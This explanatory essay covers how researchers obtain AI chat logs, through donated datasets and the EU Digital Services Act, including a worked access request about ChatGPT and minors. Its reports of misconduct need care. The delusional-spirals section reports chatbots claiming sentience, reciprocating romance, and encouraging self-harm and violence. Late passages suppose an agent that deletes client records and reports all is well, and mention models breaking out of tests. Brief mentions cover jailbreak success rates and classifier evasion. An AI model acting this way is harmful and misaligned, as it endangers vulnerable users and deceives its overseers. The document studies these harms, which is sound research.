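The earliest large collections came from websites that offered free use of AI models to people who agreed to let researchers keep the conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models. Its compilers left in unsafe exchanges so that others could study them. WildChat similarly gave visitors free access to versions of ChatGPT that usually cost money. Nicholas reports that publicly available "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get round a model's safety rules, succeeded 70% of the time when WildChat users tried them.

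| Collection | People | Conversations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | About 210,000 internet addresses | 1 million | Free website for trying models |
| WildChat-4.8M | 2.6 million | 4.7 million | Free chatbot |
| InVivoGPT (Karnam and colleagues) | 300 | 138,231 | Paid donations of ChatGPT exports |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 | 202,590 | Paid donations of ChatGPT exports |
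| Moore and colleagues (discussed below) | 19 | 4,761 | Volunteers who reported harm |

WildChat is by far the largest collection, but nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation, and its users knew from the start that strangers would read what they typed. The donors to InVivoGPT had used ChatGPT over an average of about two years, and they wrote most of their messages before any researcher approached them. Karnam and colleagues argue that this makes the donated chats a better record of ordinary behaviour.

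Long histories can reveal changes that a random sample of single messages would miss. In InVivoGPT, the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions for where to take the conversation next rose from about 11% to almost 50%. The increase was sharpest after the release of GPT-4o in 2024. This shows that the model was steering a much larger share of conversations than before, but it does not show manipulation, since a follow-up offer may simply be useful.

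Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found uses that OpenAI's standard categories hide, including translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria. They also report that the share of conversations in which people express feelings or disclose something personal grew from a few percent to a fifth or more in every country. That result is less certain because, when one of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand, only 35% of those the classifier had labelled expressive were, though it also missed some. Correcting for both errors would reduce a share of one fifth to about 9%. The researchers treat their figure as an upper bound.

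### The delusional-spirals study

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest collection, 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group, or through journalists who had investigated their stories. One of the 19 had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

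The team read through the logs and defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model then applied the codes to every message. In a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in all but one of the logs. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

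Two of the researchers checked every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 suicidal messages out of 81, and 82 violent ones out of 133. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. It did worse with violence, which it discouraged in 16.7% of cases and encouraged in 33.3%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, possibly a slip for the other figure.)

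The study cannot show how often such spirals happen, because Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users. They also cannot tell whether romantic talk prolonged the conversations or whether people already absorbed in the chatbot were more likely to talk that way. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations is much better for estimating rates. But Anthropic graded conversations one at a time, whereas the donated logs cover hundreds of conversations with the same person, sometimes over months.

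*DelusionEval* (2026) tests whether newer models still show behaviours associated with delusional spirals. Most of the identifiable chats were with GPT-4o, and a company could say it has since fixed the problem. The test takes transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, cuts them into 677 conversation histories and has newer models continue them. The newer models still showed these behaviours. Donated logs can in this way become a standard test for later models, even if few people ever see the originals.

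### Whom and what donation misses

Donors are not typical users. In the four-country study, two thirds of donors were men, and all donors did paid online jobs. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Half of their donors lived in the United States, where the GDPR does not normally protect users, so in practice they relied on OpenAI choosing to offer the same export everywhere. *LLMs as Oracles* adds that people may be reluctant to share chats because of the stigma of using AI.

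Researchers can correct for some of this bias by recruiting more women or older people, but not for the absence of people who will never take part. A fraudster has no reason to give a university evidence of the fraud, and a donor with one incriminating chat can delete it before exporting the rest. WildChat did record attempts to defeat safety rules, but it gave anonymous visitors access to models they wanted to use. Serious criminals could get the same models elsewhere without agreeing to have their chats published. Donation therefore works much better for studying harm that users suffer than harm they cause.

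The samples are also too small for studying rare events. An event that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would appear about twice in the whole four-country study. An investigator looking into one known incident, however, may need only the victim's own log.

Chat logs also contain information about people who have not agreed to share it. Users describe their partners, patients and colleagues, sometimes in more detail than they describe themselves. The GDPR allows research on such data with safeguards, and can excuse researchers from contacting each person where that would take disproportionate effort. Articles 15 and 20 also require that the copy given to a user not harm the rights of others. A donor cannot consent for the other people in the chats, which is a good reason to keep the text out of public datasets even if every donor would allow publication.

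Nobody can use GDPR rights to obtain logs of internal runs, because those rights belong to individuals whose data an organisation holds, and an internal run involves no such person. Hugging Face could not have used Article 15 to investigate the July 2026 break-in either, because companies do not have that right. Customers' own agent runs are a partial exception, because ChatGPT's exports include messages from tools as well as from the user and the model.

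### Collecting chats without the company's permission

Nicholas proposed that companies make donation easier than it is with downloaded files by adding a "Share your data with researchers" option, or an API that would let users give an approved researcher access and withdraw it later. The company would check who was requesting data, but could not block a study because it might harm the brand, or insist on approving the results before publication. Neutral outsiders could help choose the projects.

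Nicholas also saw that a company could make such a tool useless, for example by releasing prompts without answers or only a user's last five conversations. Too much access also has dangers, and he cites Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained millions of Facebook users' data through an app.

His other proposal, which does not need the company's cooperation, is for volunteers to install a browser extension that copies their chats as they appear on screen and sends them to researchers. This can capture a conversation before the user deletes it, along with details of the interface that an export leaves out. But the extension is hard to maintain because companies redesign their websites, and it works poorly with phone apps. Studies that use extensions can be tiny. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) had eight participants. For two weeks, an extension detected their conversations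 with AI models and asked them to reflect on what they had done.

Researchers fear that companies will shut down data donation projects, as Facebook has done. In 2021 it shut down New York University's Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to share the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said that the project broke its terms of service and that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required it to act. The FTC replied that the settlement did not require this. Facebook also forced the German group AlgorithmWatch to end a similar project on Instagram, citing its terms of service and the GDPR. Both projects had their users' consent and published their code, and independent reviewers had checked Ad Observer for privacy and security.

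American law gives such projects little protection. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that had accessed Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. The court held that under the federal computer crime statute, the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. A browser extension that only copies a page the user already has open is different, because it need not enter the company's systems. But a court might not accept that distinction, and a university's lawyers may be unwilling to take the risk.

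AI companies' rules add to the doubt. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found that researchers often have to guess what the companies allow. OpenAI's terms of use have long forbidden people to extract data or output automatically, with no general exception for consenting volunteers.

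Nicholas asked legislators to protect researchers who collect chats in good faith with users' consent. He also wanted legislators to assure companies that they would not be liable for a researcher's mistakes. After the Ad Observer dispute, US lawmakers introduced several bills to protect this kind of research on social media, including the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

The companies have a reasonable case on security. An extension can collect more than the volunteer agreed to share, and somebody posing as a researcher could use one to steal chats. Independent audits and a register of approved projects would deal with much of that risk. The argument that a ban protects volunteers' privacy is harder to accept, since they can download the same conversations from the company and email them to anyone.

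## Europe's researcher-access law and its record on social media

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) can force a company to give data to outside researchers without the consent of the company or its users. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of these are social networks, shops and search engines, but the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 is the most developed law on researchers' access, and its first test has been on social media.

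### Three routes to data

The text of the article, in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's online copy, contains three separate routes:

| Route | Who can use it | What data | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40(1) | The Commission, or the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base | Anything necessary to check whether the company obeys the DSA | The regulator or the Commission |
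| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers from research organisations | Data the public cannot see | The same national regulator |
| Article 40(12) | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Data that anyone can see on the service | The company, under the Commission's supervision |

Regulators can also make a company explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. But they may use the data they obtain under Article 40(1) only to check compliance, so researchers cannot get copies from them.

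Both researcher routes are limited to "systemic risks" in the EU. The DSA gives four groups of examples: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate or public security; and harm to public health, children or people's wellbeing, including gender-based violence. Vetted researchers may also study whether a company's measures against these risks work. In *The Great Data Standoff*, Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2025) point out that hate speech could fall into any of the groups, and they consider this vagueness an extra obstacle for applicants. The vagueness could equally help applicants, since a project has to fit only one group.

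### One application from start to finish

Article 40(4) could not work until the Commission had written detailed rules for it. These are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, which the Commission adopted in July 2025 and which took effect that October. An application goes through these steps:

1. Apply. The lead researcher files the application on an online portal, either with the regulator in the company's EU base or with her own national regulator, which gives an opinion and forwards it. She shows that everyone on the team belongs to a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests. She also names the funders, describes the data, explains why the project needs them and says how the team will protect them.
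2. Wait for a decision. The regulator in the company's EU base has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to approve the application or explain why it cannot. It can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which sets the form of access and the dates when access begins and ends. It also publishes a summary.
3. Deal with objections. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on only two grounds: it does not have the data, or sharing them would create significant weaknesses in its security or in the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative. The regulator has another 15 days to rule.
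4. Mediate. A company that dislikes the ruling has five working days to propose mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline. If it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days from the proposal to choose a mediator and start, and at most 40 more to finish. If they do not agree, the regulator's ruling stands.
5. Analyse the data. The company may send less sensitive data directly to the researchers. For sensitive data the regulator can insist on a secure environment, a controlled system where the team can work on the data but not take them away. Every researcher has a personal login, and the operator records who opened what.
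6. Publish. The team must make its results available free of charge within a reasonable time, while respecting the rights of the service's users.

If every step took the full time allowed, the researchers would wait about 33 weeks for the data, even without an extension or a lawsuit. A company can also go to court. The law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, says that a company in Ireland may have to appeal a reasoned request if it thinks the researcher has no right to any data.

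The rules favour researchers in some respects. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, though they may justify tighter security. The company must supply the codebooks and other documents needed to understand the data. It cannot forbid standard analysis software or impose its own deletion schedule unless the regulator's request allows it. The operator of a secure environment must provide enough computing power for the project.

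Applicants for researcher access can live anywhere in the world as long as they study risks in the EU, according to the policy paper *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. Burnat and Davidson (2026) note in *The Accountability Paradox* that "research organisation" may include a civil-society group that does scientific research for a public-interest mission. A journalist working alone would not qualify.

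Companies fought the data-access provisions. They argued that their data were too sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. The notes add that the same companies regularly sell such data. That is a fair reply to the companies where the data are the same, but a user's full viewing history is more sensitive than most of what a platform sells. There is also a serious case for vetting researchers, since Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through an academic's app.

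### The first applications

The best-documented application so far was refused. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar asked for TikTok data about the 2024 Romanian presidential election. A little-known candidate had won the first round after a surge of support on TikTok, and Romania's constitutional court annulled the result because it suspected manipulation. The team wanted to know how paid influencers and political livestreams had contributed. It asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably supply, and for non-public records such as user-reported posts and internal moderation guidelines.

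The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which decides because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland, refused the application on 19 February 2026. It found that the team had failed five of the seven conditions:

- The researchers had not proved that they qualified for vetted status.
- They had said too little about their independence from commercial interests.
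- They had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- They had not justified the data and the periods they asked for.
- They had not explained well enough what they would publish and how they would protect personal data.

The first failure was clerical. Both universities employed the researchers full time, but the documents they sent as proof were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. The other failures were substantive. The team had relied on the standards it had met to win research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is a legal procedure under Irish law, and that a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer should work on it from the start.

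Two members of this team had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 would work, and the team still failed five conditions, so a small non-profit without a legal department has little chance of succeeding alone. But the team applied before the Dutch and Irish regulators had published much of their guidance, so later applicants may do better. Goanta and Iamnitchi themselves defend a high standard of proof, because the data could expose some of Europe's most serious weaknesses.

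National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media companies, on subjects including illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Commission did not say how many they had refused. Four months later the regulators had still approved none, according to Bruns's notes of 16 September.

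The 80-working-day limit had run out for all 49 of those applications by about the second week of September, so the regulators must have refused applications, extended their deadlines or missed them. Bruns's notes suggest that extensions are common, since regulators ask applicants several rounds of questions before they consider approval.

Goanta and colleagues predicted that applications would overwhelm the few regulators responsible for most large platforms, especially Ireland's. But researchers submitted only 49 applications across the whole EU in nearly seven months. Regulators' caution is a more likely cause, because the first approvals will set precedents and companies with large legal budgets can challenge them in court.

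### Access to public posts

The companies themselves handle requests for public data under Article 40(12), a duty that has applied to the first large platforms since 2023. X has refused about three quarters of requests, while TikTok has approved about three quarters, according to another of Bruns's conference reports, which draws on companies' figures and a tracker where researchers report their experiences. Some companies also ask applicants for information that Article 40 does not require. Companies have sometimes supplied incomplete or faulty records even after approving a request.

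These requests became more important after companies closed older ways of getting data. Burnat and Davidson found that X ended its free academic programme in 2023 and then charged up to $5,000 a month for access. X promised a new research tool in January 2024 but had given no details by that December. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public posts.

Burnat and Davidson also scored 19 large services on eight parts of Article 40, using evidence up to the end of 2024. Their scores are useful for public data, but less so for vetted access, because the delegated act did not yet exist and no company could have received a vetted researcher's request.

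The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. One of the three grounds was X's failure to give researchers access to public data, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On and What to Expect*. The others were the misleading design of X's blue checkmark and its opaque archive of advertisements. The Commission objected that X's terms barred researchers from collecting public data themselves and that its application process put needless obstacles in their way. It set a separate amount for each of the three breaches. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

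In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that neither Meta nor TikTok gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). It also accused Meta of making it too hard for users to report illegal content and to challenge decisions about their posts. Preliminary findings are formal accusations, which the companies can answer before the Commission makes a final decision.

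Meta has since settled the part of the case about users, as Euronews reported on 3 December 2026 in *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes promises about reporting and complaints, and its summary does not mention researchers. The Commission has also pursued both companies over other matters. It told TikTok in November to change its feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026), and it accused Meta in December of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. None of these steps resolves the complaint about researchers' access.

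The Commission's enforcement has had two clear results for researchers, the fine on X and the commitments it accepted from the shopping site AliExpress. The Commission lists those commitments among its measures on public data for research. This record is better than that of vetted access, but a researcher refused by a company can still wait years for the Commission to act.

Some have gone to court instead. In February 2025 Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, sued X for access to public posts about the coming German election. Within days, a Berlin court ordered X to provide it. The court later ruled against the group because the case had not been urgent enough for an emergency order, but it accepted that German courts could hear such claims. Peers writes that the EU's courts have yet to settle whether private parties can enforce the DSA. Their answer matters most for research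 on elections and other short-lived events, where data that arrive after a two-year investigation may be useless.

### Asking for data that outsiders have never seen

Researchers who apply for non-public data must describe the data they want, including its format and scope, and show that they need it. Goanta and colleagues call this a standoff, because researchers cannot know what a platform stores, but platforms expect precise requests before they share anything.

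The Romanian election shows how hard it is to decide what data to request. Early evidence pointed to networks of fake accounts, undisclosed payments to influencers, and viewers' gifts of virtual coins to political livestreams. To find out whether the gifts made TikTok show a stream to more people, a researcher needs to know who sent them, when, and how the recommendation system ranked the stream before and after. TikTok may hold the payments in one database and the rankings in another, with no common identifier. It may have deleted the rankings after a month, or never stored them. A narrow request could miss data she needs, but the regulator may reject a request for everything connected with livestreams as disproportionate.

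The delegated act is meant to solve this with data catalogues. Each company must publish a description of the data researchers can request, including its structure and metadata, and suggest a suitable way to access it. The catalogue should include data on the risks the company identified in its yearly risk assessment and on its measures against them.

The catalogues have not solved the problem so far. Weller called them underdeveloped and "highly superficial", according to Bruns's notes. GESIS planned a public monitor to track them. Better compliance would help, but the rules do not require the catalogues to be complete, and companies may take confidentiality into account when they write them.

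The other gap arises because the catalogue is based on companies' own risk assessments. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accuses Meta of failing to assess properly the tactics that scammers use on Facebook and Instagram. If the Commission is right, a catalogue based on Meta's assessments could omit the data that a researcher into scams most needs. The catalogue is likely to be weakest on the risks that a company has overlooked or played down, where independent research is most valuable.

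Researchers may request data that are not listed in a catalogue. If the company replies that it does not have the data, it must justify this and offer an alternative that is good enough for the study. A researcher can therefore correct a wrong guess about what data the company holds, but only after the regulator has approved her application. She also receives the codebooks that would have helped her write the application only after it is approved.

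Other sources can help researchers work out what data to request. The delegated act gives examples, such as what individual users saw and how they responded, the results of experiments on new features, and records of changes to moderation systems. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, whose members have worked on safety at technology companies, has mapped the kinds of data that platforms keep internally. Once regulators have approved some requests, summaries of them should show applicants what others have obtained.

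Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", as Annabell (2026) notes in *Regulating a floating signifier*. Annabell argues that companies take advantage of this by treating data as anonymous, aggregated numbers in ready-made sets. Under that interpretation, a company could provide a count of the posts it removed but not the posts themselves or the instructions it gives its moderators. The delegated act's examples support a broader interpretation, since they include individual users' histories and archives of moderated content.

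A two-stage application would address the problem more directly. An approved researcher would first see the names of the databases and fields, but no user records, and would then specify what she needed. This would carry little privacy risk. Companies could object that their database structure is confidential, but the researcher could sign a non-disclosure agreement, which the delegated act already allows as a condition of access.

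### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom could create a similar system under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give information to researchers who study online safety. The Act does not itself give researchers a right to data. Ministers would have to decide who qualifies, what companies must provide and who settles disputes. The EU took almost three years after passing the DSA to adopt the delegated act covering these matters.

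In September 2026 an independent taskforce was still recommending steps towards a British scheme for researcher access. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports its conclusion that researchers face significant barriers to the data they need to study subjects such as children's wellbeing, misinformation and national security. Meta has agreed to new protections for American teenagers, including default time limits, and the British government expects similar ones for UK users. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, the taskforce report's lead author, Boutopoulou (2026), presents this as a practical reason to hurry, asking who will be able to check independently whether the protections work.

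Researchers have no equivalent right under American law. Congress has not passed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators announced as a draft in 2021 and first introduced in 2022. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would review research proposals and the Federal Trade Commission would oversee the companies' compliance. The bill would also protect researchers from some lawsuits over collecting public data, a protection the DSA does not expressly provide. American academics who study risks to Europeans can apply under the DSA to a regulator in Dublin for non-public data from American platforms.

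## What researchers can ask of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category that had previously included only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to come under the DSA's stricter tier. From January 2027 OpenAI will have to answer requests from vetted researchers. It is still unclear whether they can ask for ordinary chats or only for those in which ChatGPT searched the web.

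### The designation

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT has had a search function since October 2024. In its press release, the European Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The media lawyer Tobias Mast commented on the decision three days later in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), before the Commission had published its text. He thought the classification reasonable but warned that some of the DSA's rules fit chatbots poorly, because legislators wrote them for services that carry other people's content.

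OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Google Search has 364 million and Bing 119 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI's figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function. Jahangir (2025), in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, noted that the 120.4 million OpenAI had declared the previous autumn also covered only search users.

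The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to comply with the new duties. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) both incorrectly gave the end of November. The Irish regulator will decide on researchers' applications, as it does for TikTok, because OpenAI has its EU base in Dublin. A researcher who applied on 4 January could expect a decision around the end of April, unless the regulator extended its deadline. If every later stage took the full time allowed, the data would arrive in late August.

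### Searches and ordinary chats

*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, describes the designation as covering the parts of ChatGPT that retrieve information but not the parts that converse. In Stan's example of a local election, the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, but it may not apply if she then talks to it about whom to vote for.

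OpenAI can support this narrow reading with the Commission's past decisions. When the Commission designated Snapchat in 2023, an official said it had considered the social media part of the app, "not the messaging service", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. In January 2026 the Commission designated WhatsApp because 51.7 million people in the EU used Channels, a feature for public broadcasts, but the designation did not cover WhatsApp's private messages.

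Differences between the two services weaken the comparison with WhatsApp. WhatsApp separates channels from private messages, which people write to one another. ChatGPT users type everything into the same box, ChatGPT can search the web without being asked, and OpenAI's system writes every answer. For this reason, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, would count all ChatGPT users towards the threshold. They also state that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, but they cite a Forbes column about company culture, so the true share is uncertain.

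The designation also names ChatGPT as a whole. Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, writes in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that this leaves open whether the Commission will apply the DSA to the whole service or only to its search features. Lemoine and her co-author Mathias Vermeulen find a basis for the broader reading in Article 34(1), which tells companies what risks to assess. Applied to researchers, their argument would run as follows:

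1. Vetted researchers may study the systemic risks described in Article 34(1).
2. Those risks include any that stem from the design or functioning of a service "and its related systems".
3. ChatGPT's chat function is a system related to its search function.
4. Researchers may therefore request chats that they need in order to study such a risk.

OpenAI would probably dispute the third step. It could argue that "related systems" means systems that help the search engine work, such as ranking and advertising, and that under a broader reading Snapchat's messaging would be a related system too. The Commission's press release mentions powers to investigate "where applicable, any related system", but does not define the phrase. Before the designation, MLex reported that members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission whether search and chat were one service or two.

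A researcher can also argue for access to ordinary chats without relying on the meaning of "related systems". To learn whether web search makes ChatGPT's answers safer, she must compare answers produced with and without it. The ordinary chats would be her comparison group, and the DSA lets her request data that her study needs. OpenAI could reply that almost any data could serve as a comparison for something, so the argument is more likely to succeed if she requests a small sample on a single subject.

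Researchers' safest request is for conversations in which ChatGPT searched at least once. Many of these will also contain answers it wrote without searching, and removing those answers would make the rest hard to understand. A request for conversations with no searches may well lead to a court case.

Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that ChatGPT is partly an online platform, which the DSA defines as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public at their request. Their best evidence is custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can publish for others to find. Private prompts do not meet the definition. Shared conversations do not either, because only people with the link can open them. The platform label would therefore strengthen researchers' claim to data about custom GPTs but would not settle whether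 they can get private chats.

Stan points out that calling ChatGPT a platform might also imply that its answers are somebody else's content, because platform law protects companies from liability for what their users post. Six months before the designation, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for the search engine label on the grounds that the form of the results does not matter if people use the service to find information on the web.

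### What is public

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see, so it gives researchers little from ChatGPT, where conversations are private. Researchers could study published custom GPTs, for example by counting those that offer therapy to teenagers. They will also be able to use the public archive of advertisements that the DSA requires, because OpenAI began showing advertisements to European users in August 2026.

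A researcher might argue that ChatGPT's answers to her own test questions are public too, because anybody can ask the same questions. If the Commission agreed, OpenAI might have to tolerate automated testing that its terms of use forbid. This would help researchers find out how ChatGPT responds, but it wouldn't show them what other people ask it.

### A worked application: self-harm advice to minors

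Suppose a team at a Belgian university wants to know how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers to minors who mention self-harm, and whether searching the web makes such answers more or less common. The subject clearly qualifies as a systemic risk. The team's application might look like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Documents | OpenAI's definitions of self-harm and of a good answer; results of its tests of new safeguards; dates of model changes |
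| Flagged sample | 4,000 conversations that OpenAI's classifiers flagged for self-harm, half with a web search and half without |
| Unflagged sample | 1 million random conversations that no classifier flagged |
| Users and period | EU users who gave an age under 18; the three months before the regulator's request |
| Fields | Prompts and answers; search queries and the pages ChatGPT used; model version; date; language; age band; safety scores; refusals; whether ChatGPT suggested a helpline; a made-up account number |
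| Not requested | Names, email addresses, IP addresses, uploaded files, chain of thought |
| Safeguards | Ethics approval; a secure environment; no attempt to identify anyone; publication of totals only, with no quotations |

The flagged sample would show how ChatGPT responds when OpenAI's systems have noticed a problem. If ChatGPT gave harmful answers in 10% of conversations where it searched and 13% of those where it didn't, 2,000 conversations of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference. To test whether searching caused the difference, the team would have to compare similar prompts, because ChatGPT may search more often for factual questions than for expressions of despair.

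The other sample is for finding what OpenAI's classifiers miss. Suppose 1 in 2,000 conversations with minors involves self-harm, and the classifiers catch 90% of them. A million unflagged conversations with minors would then contain about 50 missed cases. The researchers would run their own classifier inside the secure environment. If it caught all 50 and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others, they would have about 1,050 conversations to read.

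Researchers would also need a plan for cases where a child appeared to be in danger. Only OpenAI could match the made-up account number to a person, so the researchers would have to report urgent cases to the company.

OpenAI would probably first argue that chats without a search are not part of a search engine. That argument does not fit either of the two grounds on which a company can ask the regulator to change a request, so OpenAI might have to go to court. Researchers could prepare by filing separate applications for chats with and without a search, so that a dispute over chats without a search would be less likely to delay access to the others.

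OpenAI could also say that it lacks some of the data. It cannot supply deleted conversations, and a teenager may delete a chat about self-harm for fear that a parent will read it. Some minors also claim to be adults. The team would have to accept and report these gaps, but they are no reason to withhold the records that exist.

Privacy is a more serious objection. The children wrote about wanting to hurt themselves without knowing that a researcher might read it, and a child's story can identify her even without her name. The team can answer that software would examine most of the conversations and people would read only about 5,000. A regulator might reasonably lower that number, or require the team to show that its classifier works on a small sample before running it on a million conversations.

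The safety scores would raise a different problem, because someone who knew exactly what triggers a classifier could learn to evade it. The team could study the scores in the secure environment and publish only the error rates.

OpenAI might offer summary statistics instead, like the estimates it published in 2025 of how many users were in crisis. The team should refuse an offer of statistics alone, because the study is meant to test the definitions and classifiers behind them. A better compromise would be for OpenAI to run the team's classifier on its own systems and let the researchers read a random sample of the results.

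### The request about Google's AI Overviews

The nearest precedent is a request for much less sensitive data. In October 2025, in the first week of vetted access, AlgorithmWatch asked for data about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. It wanted to know how many people still visited websites after a search and how many read the summary and stayed on Google. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains the concern that news sites will lose the visitors they depend on. When AlgorithmWatch tested AI Overviews in September 2025, several summaries named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he left office.

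AlgorithmWatch sent the application to the German regulator. In September 2026, Lemoine and Vermeulen described AlgorithmWatch as already using vetted access, although regulators had not yet approved any applications. PPC Land reports that six of the eight applications the German regulator received by the end of 2025 were withdrawn, but it does not name the applicants.

If regulators approve AlgorithmWatch's request, they will have accepted that researchers can study AI-written answers inside a search engine. That would help anyone who wants data on ChatGPT's searches. It would not show whether regulators would release conversations, because AlgorithmWatch asked only about visits to websites.

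The group had also tried to get data on chatbots before the 2024 European Parliament elections. It applied on 17 February 2024, the day vetted access was due to begin, but the system did not start working for another 20 months.

### Which questions fit the law

A research question must concern a systemic risk in the EU, and the logs needed to answer it must come from the designated service or a related system. The table shows whether some common questions about misuse and misalignment meet both requirements.

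| Question | Listed risk | Are the logs within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Does ChatGPT encourage delusions or self-harm? | Wellbeing; minors | Yes if it searched the web; otherwise disputed |
| Does it mislead voters? | Elections; public debate | Yes if it searched the web; otherwise disputed |
| Do propagandists use it to write posts? | Elections; public debate | Mostly disputed, as writing a post may need no search |
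| Do criminals use it for fraud or malware? | Illegal content; perhaps public security | Mostly disputed |
| Does it help people plan biological attacks? | Public security | Disputed, with strong security objections |
| Does it flatter or deceive its users? | Only if this leads to a listed harm | Partly |
| Do agents damage a business customer's systems? | None that clearly fits | Probably not, if they run through the API |
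| Do unreleased models break out of tests? | Perhaps public security | Probably not |

Crime is a difficult case because the DSA refers to the "dissemination" of illegal content, and a chatbot's answer goes to one person. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the law also addresses illegal activities, and that a chatbot can adapt criminal instructions to each user. Their argument is a good reason for OpenAI to assess the risk, but a regulator might still decide that a private answer does not count as dissemination.

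The Digital Services Act is less suited to research on misalignment because it defines risks by their effects on people and society, regardless of the model's objectives. A researcher could request data on a chatbot that agrees with everything its users say, since this can harm their mental health. She would struggle to justify a request about a model that hides its reasoning but has caused no known harm.

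Researchers would find it even harder to get logs from agents that companies run internally. Suppose an accounting firm's agent, which uses an OpenAI model through the API, deletes a client's records and reports that all is well. One firm's loss is hardly a systemic risk, and the Commission designated ChatGPT rather than the API. If the same fault affected thousands of firms, a researcher could make a better case that the risk was systemic, but the logs would still come from the API, which the designation doesn't cover. She would have a better chance of getting logs from an agent that a consumer runs in ChatGPT to compare flights, because it searches the web.

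The internal run logs from the Hugging Face break-in are even further from the DSA's reach. The break-in may have threatened public security, but it happened during a test of OpenAI's models and did not involve ChatGPT users.

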